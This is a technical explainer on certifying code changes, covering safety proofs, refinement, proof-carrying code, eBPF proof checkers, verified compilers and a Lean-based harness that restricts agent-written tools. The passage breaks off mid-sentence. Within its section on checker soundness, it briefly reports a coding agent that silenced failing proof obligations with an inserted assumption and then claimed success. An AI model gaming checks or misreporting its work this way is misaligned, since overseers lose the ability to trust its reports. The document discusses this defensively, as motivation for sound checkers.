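# Certifying machine-made code changes with proof-carrying code and translation validation

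## Code changes, certificates and what "same behavior" means

A certified code change is an edit to a program that comes with evidence about what the edit does. The edit, or rewrite, replaces all or part of the old program with new code. The evidence is called a certificate, and a separate, much smaller program called a checker accepts or rejects it. These ideas came from work on compilers, which rewrite every program they translate, and on code downloaded from untrusted computers. In both cases, people have to rely on code that won't be read line by line.

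Ordinary software development is now in much the same position. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI tools. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a shared codebase) to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share of reverted changes stayed flat, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but reverts are a coarse measure that misses many defects.

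Other evidence points the same way, but less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations, the human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that its Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and no outside party has verified the internal records behind the figure. Adding AI reviewers may not be enough to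 handle the volume of code to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up.

Some coding agents propose and install changes to their own code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes them from systems like AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs for a task but does not change itself. The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrites itself by comparing its past attempts at coding tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, keep the language model fixed and let the agent edit everything around it: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Their agent improved from 60.0 to 85.6 percent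 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. In their system, a new version replaces its parent if it compiles, has the required interfaces and passes a few smoke tests. Most comparable systems use benchmark scores to decide which versions to develop further. Neither these checks nor benchmark scores prove what a new version will do on untested inputs.

### Three claims about a sort routine

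What might one want proved? Take a routine that sorts an array `a` of `n` integers by insertion:

```
sort(a, n):
    for i from 1 to n-1:
        x = a[i]
        j = i
        while j > 0 and a[j-1] > x:
            a[j] = a[j-1]
            j = j - 1
        a[j] = x
```

One claim is that the routine never reads or writes outside its array. This is a safety policy, a partial specification that lists only what code must never do. It concerns a single program, and it holds here because the loop tests `j > 0` before it reads `a[j-1]`. Swapping the two tests, a seemingly harmless change, would make the routine read `a[-1]` whenever an element belongs at the front. The policy is weak, since a routine that does nothing satisfies it.

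Now suppose an agent replaces insertion sort with merge sort, which is much faster on long arrays. The claim to certify is preservation, which means that the new routine returns the same result as the old one for every array. Nobody has to define sorting, because the old routine serves as the standard. But if the old routine returned a wrong answer for some array, a valid certificate of preservation guarantees that the new one returns the same wrong answer.

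Suppose instead that the new version should also remove duplicates, so that 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3 rather than 1, 3, 3. Comparison with the old program can no longer show that the edit is correct, because a correct edit must give a different output whenever the input contains duplicates. Somebody must write a specification, a formal statement, separate from the code, of what the program must do. For this routine it could require that each element of the output be strictly smaller than the next, and that a value occur in the output exactly when it occurs in the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returns an empty array would meet the specification.

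Full specifications like these take work, and in practice people write them selectively. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including cryptography and network protocols, in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with an automatic prover. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. The proofs established functional correctness for selected primitives and, for the rest, the absence of run-time errors, which is a safety policy. The prover missed some defects, which had to be resolved by running tests with known answers, comparing the code with other implementations, or having people read the specifications.

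### Hard to find, easy to check

Proving any of these claims may take a long search, whereas checking a finished proof takes none. A small example from Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, makes the difference concrete. Let x and y each be true or false, and impose four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment meets all four conditions. If one did, the solver could offer it as evidence, and anyone could check it by plugging it in. The answer "unsatisfiable" alone gives the user nothing to check, so the solver also has to write down a proof. The first step of the proof adds a fifth condition, "x", with the hint "1, 2". If x were false, condition 1 would force y to be true, and condition 2 would fail. The second step derives the contradiction, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Condition 5 makes x true, condition 3 then forces y to be true, and condition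 4 fails. The checker follows the hints in order, so it never has to choose which condition to use next.

One could try all four assignments of two variables, but 300 variables have more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a solver may take hours to find which steps to write. The certificate can also be long, but the checker's work depends on that length, not on the size of the solver's search space. The question of whether the old and new sort routines differ on any array of eight 32-bit numbers translates into a much larger formula of the same kind, and one hopes the answer is "unsatisfiable".

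A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it never rejects a true one. If the checker is sound, no certificate for a false claim will pass, so it does not matter who produced the certificate or why. This matters for agents because they do cut corners. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof obligations by inserting an assumption and then reported success. A checker has to block such moves. Everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it claims is called the trusted base, and the producer is not part of it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) concludes that when an agent supplies a proof with its code, an engineer could read a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of implementation. This is worthwhile if the specification captures what people wanted, which a proof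 cannot establish.

Two kinds of tool produce most of the proofs. The first, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, extends the search above from true-or-false variables to integers, machine words and arrays. To show that two routines agree on every input, a tool has the solver search for an input on which they differ. The solver finds one, reports that none exists, or runs out of time. It needs no human help, but it is a large program and has bugs. Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from four solvers, including the widely used z3.

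With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or a program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small kernel checks every step. Proof assistants suit claims about arrays of every length or numbers of every width, which are awkward for SMT solvers, but they require a great deal of proof writing. Language models have begun to write these proofs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model either completes a Lean proof that a compiler transformation is correct or proposes a counterexample. The test set had 148 transformations, half of them invalid. The system settled 147 of them, and the Lean kernel checked each verdict. The kernel must find no gaps and no unusual axioms, and the model may not change the statement it has to prove. Under these rules, a wrong guess by the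 model only wastes time.

### Behavior, equivalence and refinement

Whether a new routine behaves the same as the old one depends on which differences count. The usual definition comes from compiler verification. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In its definition, a program can terminate, run forever, or "go wrong", for instance by reading outside an array. Each behavior also includes a trace of the program's input and output operations, but not its variable names, memory layout, intermediate values or running time. By this standard, insertion sort and merge sort have the same behavior even though they share almost no steps.

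A definition of "same behavior" that ignores running time is the right standard for a sort routine, but it may be the wrong one for a routine that compares passwords. An attacker who can measure the running time can sometimes infer how much of a guess was correct, and a faster comparison that leaks this information still counts as the same behavior under this definition.

Write A ⇓ b when program A can run with observable behavior b. The programs A and B are equivalent if they have exactly the same behaviors:

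for every b: A ⇓ b if and only if B ⇓ b

Leroy calls this too strong to be usable for a compiler, and gives two reasons. The old program may leave a choice open, as C does with the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression, and the compiler has to pick one order. The old program may also go wrong where the new one does not. If it divides by zero and never uses the result, an optimizer will delete the division, and the crash disappears with it. Refinement makes room for both. B refines A when

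A is safe implies that, for every b: if B ⇓ b then A ⇓ b

where "safe" means that A never goes wrong. The new program may do less than the old one was allowed to do, never more.

The condition about safety matters most in languages with undefined behavior, where the language's rules place no requirement on what the program does in certain cases. Signed integer overflow in C is the standard example. A compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true", although on most hardware adding one to the largest integer gives a negative number, which would make the test false. The old program had no defined result for that value of x, so the new one may give any result. The reverse replacement is not allowed, because it would introduce an undefined result where "true" had a defined one. Compilers depend on this freedom for much of the speed of the code they produce, and a checker that required equivalence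 would reject many ordinary optimizations. Liao and colleagues apply the rule to each input separately, so the compiler must still preserve defined results for other inputs when one input leads to undefined behavior.

The sort routine with its two loop tests swapped shows the same asymmetry. In C, reading `a[-1]` is undefined, so replacing the version that can make this read with the one that avoids it is a refinement. The reverse replacement is not, even if both versions return the same arrays on the machine at hand. Where the old program has undefined behavior, a certificate of refinement does not restrict what the new program does. An agent that rewrites buggy C code can therefore change what happens on the inputs that trigger the bug and still have a valid certificate. This problem does not arise for deterministic programs with no undefined behavior, because refinement and equivalence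 are then the same.

Refinement also connects the claims about the sort routine. In *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, Goswami (2026) argues that tests, type checks and proofs are different kinds of guarantee, not points on one scale of strength, so one can replace another only where an explicit rule connects them. Leroy supplies such a rule: if A satisfies a specification of its observable behavior and B refines A, then B satisfies it too. Once someone has proved that insertion sort stays inside its array and sorts correctly, a certificate that merge sort refines insertion sort is enough to establish both facts about merge sort.

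### Chains of small rewrites

If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. Suppose A is safe. Then every behavior of B is a behavior of A, and no behavior of A goes wrong, so B is also safe. Because B is safe, every behavior of C is a behavior of B, and therefore of A.

A long series of program changes can be verified one step at a time, without directly comparing the last program with the first. CompCert translates C to machine code in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages, and each pass needs only its own proof. The proof usually uses a simulation relation, which is a relation between the states of the two programs that holds at the start and continues to hold as both run. An agent that makes a thousand small refactorings could do the same, with a certificate for each.

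Certificates for individual steps combine to cover a whole chain of changes, provided that every step is certified and all the certificates use the same notion of observable behavior. Weaker evidence becomes less reliable as the chain grows. Language models sometimes change behavior by accident when they refactor, and if each of a hundred steps had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole chain would be right about 37 percent of the time. A step that changes behavior on purpose starts a new chain, and the certificates after it show that later programs refine the changed program but do not relate them to the original.

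### What no checker can decide

No program can take any two routines and always answer correctly whether they are equivalent. By Rice's theorem, from 1951, no algorithm can decide a property of what programs do, unless every program has the property or none does. To prove this for equivalence using the sort routine, we can take any program P and build a routine that runs P to the end, discards the result, and then sorts. This routine is equivalent to plain `sort` exactly when P halts. A procedure that decided equivalence would therefore decide whether arbitrary programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

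Certificates help with this only partly, because every sound checker rejects some correct rewrites whatever certificate comes with them. The proof uses another routine that, given an array of length n, runs P for n steps, then sorts in descending order if P has finished and normally otherwise. This routine agrees with `sort` on every array exactly when P never halts. If a sound checker accepted some certificate for every correct rewrite, one could decide whether P halts by running P while trying every possible certificate for this routine, shortest first. Eventually either P would stop or a certificate would pass, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

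Because real computers have finite memory, whether two programs behave the same is decidable in principle, but ten 32-bit integers allow 2^320 inputs. Tools often check only a narrower claim, such as that the programs agree for one integer width or for the first few iterations of a loop, and even then the solver may time out.

A sound automatic checker must therefore reject some correct rewrites, or fail to reach a verdict on them. Leroy advises that a program comparing old code with new should answer "false" whenever it cannot establish the relation between them. He also notes that a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified, although it is useless. Soundness therefore doesn't determine how many worthwhile rewrites a checker accepts, and the only way to find out is to test it on real ones.

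Wrongly rejecting a behavior-preserving change does little harm, because the old program still works and is merely slower or harder to read. Ren and colleagues' agent already discards any descendant that fails its checks and keeps the parent, though it uses smoke tests instead of proofs. Rejection does more harm when the rewrite repairs a security hole, but such a rewrite changes behavior, so preservation is the wrong requirement for it.

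Accepting a rejected rewrite because it passes its tests means relying on weaker evidence. Tests show how code behaves only on the inputs someone chose, while a certificate covers every input within its claim. The sort routine with its loop conditions swapped could return the right array in every test and still read memory that does not belong to it.

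## Proof-carrying code: a safety proof attached to the program

The fault in the reordered sort routine matters most when the routine shares memory with something valuable. This problem arose in operating systems in the 1990s with packet filters. A program that monitors a network usually needs only some of the packets, and the most efficient place to discard the rest is inside the operating system's kernel, which has access to all of the machine's memory. So the program gives the kernel a short routine, the packet filter, and the kernel runs it on every packet that arrives. A filter that writes to the wrong address can crash the machine or take it over.

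One remedy is to check each memory access while the filter runs, which slows the processing of every packet. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed doing all the checking at installation instead. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the supplier of a filter attaches a proof that the filter never makes a forbidden access. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the filter at full speed.

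### The protocol

In proof-carrying code, the host runs the code and the producer supplies it. The host begins by publishing a safety policy with three parts. The first is the verification-condition generator, a procedure that reads a program and computes a formula called the verification condition. If this formula is true, the program is safe. The second is a set of proof rules, which define the inferences a proof may use. The third is the precondition, which describes what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code, such as which register holds the packet's address.

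The producer writes or compiles the machine code, runs the published generator on it, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and proof in one file. The host runs the generator again on the code it received, so it never relies on the producer's account of what needed proving. It then checks that every step of the proof follows the rules and that the proof ends in exactly the formula the host generated. If both checks pass, the host loads the code and can call it any number of times with no added checks at run time.

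Necula and Lee define "safe" with an abstract machine, a mathematical model of the DEC Alpha processor with checks added. The model requires `readable(a)` before it loads a word from address a, and `writable(a)` before it stores one there. If a check fails, the model has no next step and is stuck. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real processor makes no such checks, but it behaves exactly as the model does when it runs a safe program. The paper's safety theorem establishes that if the verification condition has a proof, no run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition can get stuck.

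### A filter proved by hand

Suppose the kernel calls a filter with the packet's address in register r1 and its length in bytes in r2, and reads the answer from r0. A simplified version of Necula and Lee's precondition is:

- r2 is at least 64, the minimum length of an Ethernet packet, and less than 2^32.
- For every i, if 0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8, then `readable(r1 + i)`.

The following filter fetches the eight bytes at offset 64 if the packet is long enough to have any:

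```
1.  SUBQ r2, 64, r4     r4 = r2 - 64
2.  BEQ  r4, L          if r4 = 0, go to L
3.  LDQ  r0, 64(r1)     r0 = the word at address r1 + 64
L.  RET                 return
```

The generator works backwards from the end. For each instruction, it computes what must be true just before that instruction runs. The return requires nothing here, so its condition is "true". A load requires a readable address, and it also requires the next condition to hold once the loaded word is in its register. A branch requires the condition at its target if it jumps, and the next instruction's condition if it doesn't. For arithmetic, the generator takes the next condition and replaces the destination register with the expression assigned to it. This gives:

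```
L.  true
3.  readable(r1 + 64)
2.  if r4 ≠ 0, then readable(r1 + 64)
1.  if r2 - 64 ≠ 0, then readable(r1 + 64)
```

The verification condition is that the precondition implies line 1, for all register values and all contents of memory. The proof is short:

1. Assume r2 − 64 ≠ 0. Then r2 ≠ 64.
2. By the precondition r2 ≥ 64, so r2 > 64.
3. The number 64 is therefore at least 0, less than r2, and a multiple of 8.
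4. Taking i = 64 in the second part of the precondition gives `readable(r1 + 64)`.

The proof rules have to describe the processor's 64-bit arithmetic, in which large sums wrap around to small ones. One of Necula and Lee's rules lets a proof cancel an addition against a subtraction only when the original value fits in a register.

The precondition needs as much care as the proof. In a 65-byte packet, the word at offset 64 extends seven bytes past the end, but it is readable under the policy because its first byte lies inside the packet. A host with this policy has to pad its packet buffers to whole words. Otherwise, reading that word goes out of bounds even though the proof is valid.

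### What happens if someone alters the file

An attacker who intercepts the file can change the code, the proof or both. Suppose the attacker deletes the branch on line 2. The host's generator now computes `readable(r1 + 64)` with no condition. This does not follow from the precondition, because the packet may be only 64 bytes long. No proof of it exists, so the host rejects the file whatever the attacker puts in the proof section.

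Changing the offset from 64 to 56 makes the load safe for every packet, but the host still rejects the file because the enclosed proof is of a formula about offset 64. The attacker could write a new proof, but then the host would have a safe program with a valid proof of its safety. Renaming r4 to r5 throughout does not change the formula, since r4 does not appear in it. The code remains safe, and the old proof still passes.

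A more awkward change switches the destination of the load from r0 to r5. Nothing after the load depends on either register, so the formula is again the same and the host accepts the file. The filter now returns whatever r0 held before the call. Necula and Lee call proof-carrying code tamper-proof, meaning that undetected tampering cannot violate the safety policy. This protects the host, but the filter's owner can still receive wrong answers. A digital signature would have detected the change, but it shows only where code came from, and anyone can sign an unsafe program.

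The checker can be very small. Necula and Lee encoded formulas and proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a typed language in which a proof has the right type only if every step follows the rules. Checking a proof therefore means checking its type, and their checker took about five pages of C.

### Why a loop needs an invariant

The backward calculation breaks down when a program jumps backwards. Consider a routine that adds up all the words in a packet:

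```
    i = 0; total = 0
L:  if i >= r2, return total
    total = total + the word at address r1 + i
    i = i + 8
    go to L
```

To find the condition at L, the generator needs the condition after the loop's body, which is the condition at L. Unrolling the loop would avoid the circle, but the precondition allows packets long enough for half a billion rounds. The producer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches L. Here "i is a multiple of 8" is enough. The generator can now treat the loop as a piece of straight code and produce three conditions:

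- On entry, 0 is a multiple of 8.
- If i is a multiple of 8 and i < r2, then `readable(r1 + i)`. This follows from the precondition, because a register never holds a negative number.
- If i is a multiple of 8, so is i + 8.

The host does not have to trust the invariant. If the producer claims that i is always 0, the third condition becomes false. If the producer supplies an invariant that places no constraints on the program's state, the second becomes unprovable, because i might be misaligned.

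Necula and Lee considered finding invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically, and they wrote their invariants by hand. Their example was a routine of 39 instructions that computes the checksum of an internet packet header. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. A producer who cannot prove that an access is safe can insert a run-time test before it, which makes the proof easier but the program slower. If the summing loop tested that i is a multiple of 8, its invariant would not need to include that condition.

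Invariants also help keep proofs small. In principle, a proof can grow exponentially with the length of a program, particularly through long runs of conditionals, and an invariant in the middle splits the formula into separate pieces. However, the loop conditions above do not guarantee that the loop ends. Necula and Lee's packet-filter policy ensured termination by forbidding backward jumps.

### The packet-filter experiment

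Necula and Lee hand-coded four filters in Alpha assembly language and attached a proof to each. Each file contains the code, the proof and a table of the proof rules used.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
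| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A simple theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to produce each one, and it sometimes stopped until the programmer supplied a missing arithmetic fact.

On a recorded trace of 200,000 packets, these filters were faster than all three alternatives. The Berkeley Packet Filter, an interpreter that checks memory accesses as it runs, took about ten times as long per packet. The certified filters ran about 25 percent faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts checks into machine code. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a programming language whose rules exclude unsafe memory access. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets against the Berkeley Packet Filter, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against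 software fault isolation. Dividing the checking time by these counts gives savings of roughly 1.4, 0.16 and 0.06 microseconds per packet. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took about half a minute.

Removing the checks explains only part of these differences. The Berkeley Packet Filter comparison is between machine code and an interpreter, and the Modula-3 comparison is between hand-tuned code and a compiler's output. Software fault isolation is the fairest comparison because Necula and Lee added checks to the same assembly code, although they used a looser policy that let a filter read anywhere in the 2,048-byte block holding the packet. The 25 percent difference is therefore the best estimate of the gain from using proofs. The filters were also easy for the prover to handle because they were short and had no loops.

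### The condition generator is trusted too

In this protocol the host trusts the generator, but not the producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. If the programmer who wrote the generator forgot the readability requirement for one kind of load instruction, the generator would compute formulas that are too weak. Producers would prove these formulas, and the checker would accept unsafe programs because their proofs are valid. An error in the proof rules could also let unsafe programs through, because one false rule can be enough to prove anything.

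For the Alpha instructions above, the generator's rules fit on a page. Real languages need many more. Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a later system, Touchstone, whose policy for the Java type system has about 150 proof rules. Touchstone's generator also has to handle loops, function calls and indirect jumps, using annotations from the producer.

Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, asked who would verify the verifier, and proposed using the smallest possible set of axioms and the simplest possible checker. In a foundational system, the host defines in logic what each machine instruction does and what it means for a run to be safe. The producer must then prove directly that the program is safe in this sense. The generator's rules for loads, branches and arithmetic can still appear in the proof, but only as lemmas that the producer has proved from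 the definition of the machine. If the lemma for loads left out the requirement that the address be readable, it would be false and the producer could not prove it.

Proof-carrying code makes the producer's job much harder. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), which describes a checker for such a system, says that the techniques for generating the proofs can be complex, while the checker stays simple. Necula says his verifier is more complex and therefore somewhat less trustworthy, but it requires less work from producers and has handled very large programs.

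A middle course is to keep the generator and prove it correct once. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this in Isabelle/HOL in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*. They proved a generic generator sound, then applied it to a small assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow. This approach seems better when one host will check many programs, since nobody has to repeat the argument about the generator in every proof.

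### Proofs for the Linux kernel

The Berkeley Packet Filter has since grown into eBPF, a system that runs user-supplied programs inside the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. Linux checks these programs with a built-in analyzer, the eBPF verifier, which needs no proof from the producer but rejects many safe programs.

In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) describe a program that writes two records one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up n bytes, with n between 0 and 800, and the second takes up the remaining 800 − n. The second record always fits, because it ends at byte n + (800 − n) = 800. However, the eBPF verifier tracks the second record's starting position and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

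In November 2025, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) to the Linux developers as a remedy. When the verifier cannot establish a safety check C on some path through the program, it builds a formula stating that the program takes this path and C fails. It passes the formula to an SMT solver outside the kernel. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver returns a proof, the kernel checks it, and verification continues. The proof for the buffer example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It shows that the sum is exactly 800, which contradicts the claim that it exceeds 800.

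With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The kernel benefits from the reasoning of a solver with more than 500,000 lines of code, but the code that must be trusted to check the proofs is only about 5,000 lines.

Sun reported that automated tools for detecting memory errors found none in the five-thousand-line checker. When Cai and colleagues tried to verify it formally, they found 13 bugs, including unsound rules, out-of-bounds memory accesses, and proof steps whose conclusions the checker accepted without verifying. The 33-step proof above contained one such unchecked step. Cai and colleagues also showed that a forged certificate could get an unsafe program into the kernel.

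Keel, a replacement for BCF's checker, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof extends to the C implementation, which avoids memory errors and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted everything that BCF's checker did, along with 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker had wrongly rejected. Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's checker. Verification did not make the checker slower here, and the bugs in BCF's checker are good evidence that even a small checker needs verification.

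Appel's objection still applies to the eBPF verifier, which Cai and colleagues trust to build the formula that Keel receives. Keel's guarantee covers only that formula, and an error in the verifier could make the formula unsatisfiable even though the access is unsafe. Cai and colleagues also trust the program that prints their verified code as C, the C compiler, and their formal descriptions of machine arithmetic and of the kernel functions that Keel calls.

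Some systems stay closer to the 1996 protocol. In Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and colleagues also describe, the compiler generates the proofs in advance and embeds them in the program file. In *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their eBPF programs, a compiler translates the annotations along with the code, and a lightweight proof checker verifies the resulting bytecode.

### Agents that extend themselves

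An AI agent that writes its own tools is also a producer of untrusted code. *L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes a harness, the software that carries out a language model's requests. The harness is written in Lean, which is also a programming language. An agent that repeats a procedure can write it as a Lean program. If the harness accepts it, the program becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts.

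L3M uses types where Necula and Lee used a formula and a separate proof. A program can affect the outside world only through eleven groups of operations, such as reading files or using the network, and its type lists the groups it may use. The type of a program that counts "TODO" comments in source code lists only file reading. If the agent adds a line that fetches a web page, the program no longer type-checks until the list also includes the network. A person can therefore read the type as a permission request, without reading the code.

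When an agent starts, the harness creates capability tokens for whatever the agent's grant allows. A token is a value that only the harness can construct, and each operation on the outside world requires the matching token. An agent without a network token can write a program that requests network access, but the harness will not offer that program as a tool.

L3M calls an accepted program "sealed", and it applies three checks before accepting one:

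- The program must be a single expression of a restricted form. L3M checks this before Lean processes the code fully, because that processing can itself execute code. The program may not use unsafe definitions, construct tokens, or assume axioms beyond Lean's standard three, which also excludes Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
- The program must have the required type, so it cannot use an operation that it has not listed.
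- Its list must lie within what L3M allows for such programs, and the agent's tokens must cover it.

Some checking remains at run time. The type indicates that a program may use the network, but the token specifies which hosts it may contact, and the harness compares each web address with the token when the program makes the call. A proof in Necula and Lee's scheme would have to rule out forbidden addresses before the program runs.

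A machine-checked theorem covers part of the admission check. It establishes that an accepted program directly names only definitions that L3M classifies as safe. It does not cover what those definitions do, or the whole process of loading a program. Eisenach and colleagues say that nothing proves that malicious Lean source cannot affect the machine while L3M loads it. They rely on the design and on tests for that. The build process, not a theorem, ensures that nobody can forge a token. The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files that make system calls, the code that carries out operations, the Linux kernel, and several standard programs such as Git. This base is much larger than Appel's minimum, but it does not include a language model's output.

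The benefit to agents is still modest. Eisenach and colleagues ran L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. Without access to a shell, agents solved 27.0 percent of the tasks when they could load their own programs and 24.3 percent when they could not, a difference of one task. With a shell, they solved 41.7 percent.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) attach a proof to each action instead of each program. For instance, an agent with a travel budget of 2,000 euros must prove before each booking that its total spending will stay within budget.

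### Safe programs with wrong answers

The packet filter above has a bug. When a packet is exactly 64 bytes long, the filter skips the load and returns whatever was in r0, so the kernel may keep or discard the packet arbitrarily. The safety proof is still valid because the policy doesn't cover r0. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) notes that proof-carrying code does not attempt to show that compiled code preserves the meaning of its source. L3M has the same limit, because an agent's replacement for a working tool can stay within its permissions and still return wrong results.

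A host could use the same protocol to check more than safety. Necula and Lee's policies allow a postcondition, a statement that must hold when the code returns, but for the packet filters they set it to "true", which always holds. A host could instead require a particular value in r0, if it had a specification of the right answer, or require a proof that the new filter gives the same results as an earlier, trusted one.

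## Verified compilers: one proof for every program

Proof-carrying code requires a new proof for each program. If one tool makes all the changes, a single proof that the tool is correct can replace these separate proofs. That proof covers everything the tool produces, so individual outputs need no certificates. Compilers suit this approach well because a compiler is one fixed program that translates many others.

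### What CompCert's theorem states

Leroy models the CompCert compiler as a function Comp. Given a source program S, it returns either OK(C), where C is the compiled program, or Error. As before, S ⇓ B means that S can run with observable behavior B. The preservation theorem is:

for all S, C and B: if Comp(S) = OK(C), S ⇓ B, and B does not go wrong, then C ⇓ B

By CompCert's theorem, if the compiler produces code and the source program runs without undefined behavior, the compiled program does what the source program does. CompCert treats fewer cases as undefined than the C standard does. For instance, it gives signed overflow a definite result, so replacing `x + 1 > x` with "true", which the standard permits, would violate the theorem.

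The compiler may also return Error, even for a program without mistakes. *Context and motivations*, a page on CompCert's website, gives the example of a function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables, which no 32-bit processor could run.

The theorem starts from a behavior of the old program and concludes that the new one shares it, whereas refinement requires the reverse. Leroy chose the forward direction because the proof can then follow the source program as it runs. The theorem still implies refinement if the compiled program is deterministic, because the behavior it shares with the source is then the only one it has for given inputs. CompCert's output is single-threaded assembly code, for which determinism is easy to prove.

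Memory use, like running time, is not part of the observable behavior, and the proof assumes unlimited memory. The compiler may move variables from registers to the stack, so a source program that fits in a given amount of stack space can become a compiled program that runs out of it, as *A formally verified compiler back-end* acknowledges.

### A compiler small enough to prove by hand

The first published compiler proof, from 1967, concerned the translation of arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine. A small version shows how such proofs work. The source language has whole numbers, variables and addition. The machine keeps a stack of numbers and has three instructions: `PUSH n` puts n on the stack, `LOAD x` puts the value of x there, and `ADD` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The whole compiler is:

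```
comp(n)       = PUSH n
comp(x)       = LOAD x
comp(e1 + e2) = comp(e1), comp(e2), ADD
```

To compare the two programs as they run, we need to know what counts as a step in the source. Let evaluation go from left to right. Each step either turns a number or variable into a computed value, written in brackets, or adds two computed values. If x is 5 and y is 1, the expression x + (y + 2) and its compiled code run like this:

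```
source expression      stack      instructions left
x + (y + 2)            empty      LOAD x, LOAD y, PUSH 2, ADD, ADD
[5] + (y + 2)          5          LOAD y, PUSH 2, ADD, ADD
[5] + ([1] + 2)        5 1        PUSH 2, ADD, ADD
[5] + ([1] + [2])      5 1 2      ADD, ADD
[5] + [3]              5 3        ADD
[8]                    8          none
```

Every row fits the same description. The stack holds the bracketed values in order, and the instructions left are the compiled form of the expression, if a bracketed value compiles to nothing. This is the simulation relation, written S ~ T for a source state S and a machine state T. The proof has to show that the relation holds at the start, that it gives the right answer at the end, and that every source step preserves it:

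```
S1  ~  T1
 |      |
 v      v
S2  ~  T2
```

Given that S1 ~ T1 and that the source steps from S1 to S2, we must find a machine step from T1 to some T2 with S2 ~ T2. There are three cases:

- The source evaluates a number n. Everything to its left is already a value and compiles to nothing, so the next instruction is `PUSH n`. It adds n to the stack, where the relation requires it.
- The source evaluates a variable. The argument is the same, with `LOAD` in place of `PUSH`.
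- The source adds [m] and [n]. These are the last two values computed, so they are on top of the stack, and the next instruction is `ADD`.

That completes the proof for expressions of every size. A run of a thousand steps is a thousand of these squares joined end to end.

### Steps that disappear

Suppose we add an optimization that replaces e + 0 with e before the compiler generates stack code. Evaluating x + 0 takes three steps, and evaluating x takes one, so two source steps now have no counterpart. We could relax the diagram to let each source step match zero or more steps of the new program. That is enough for programs that terminate, but not for those that run forever.

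In a language with loops, a faulty compiler could delete a loop that runs forever doing nothing. The compiled program would then go straight to the next statement, which prints "done". We can relate every source state inside the loop to the compiled program's state just before it prints. Each time the source program takes a step, the compiled program takes none, and their states remain related. The relaxed diagram therefore holds at every step, even though the compiled program prints "done" and the source program never does. *A formally verified compiler back-end* calls this the infinite stuttering problem.

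The solution is to attach a measure to each source state, such as a whole number that is never negative. Every source step must then satisfy one of two conditions:

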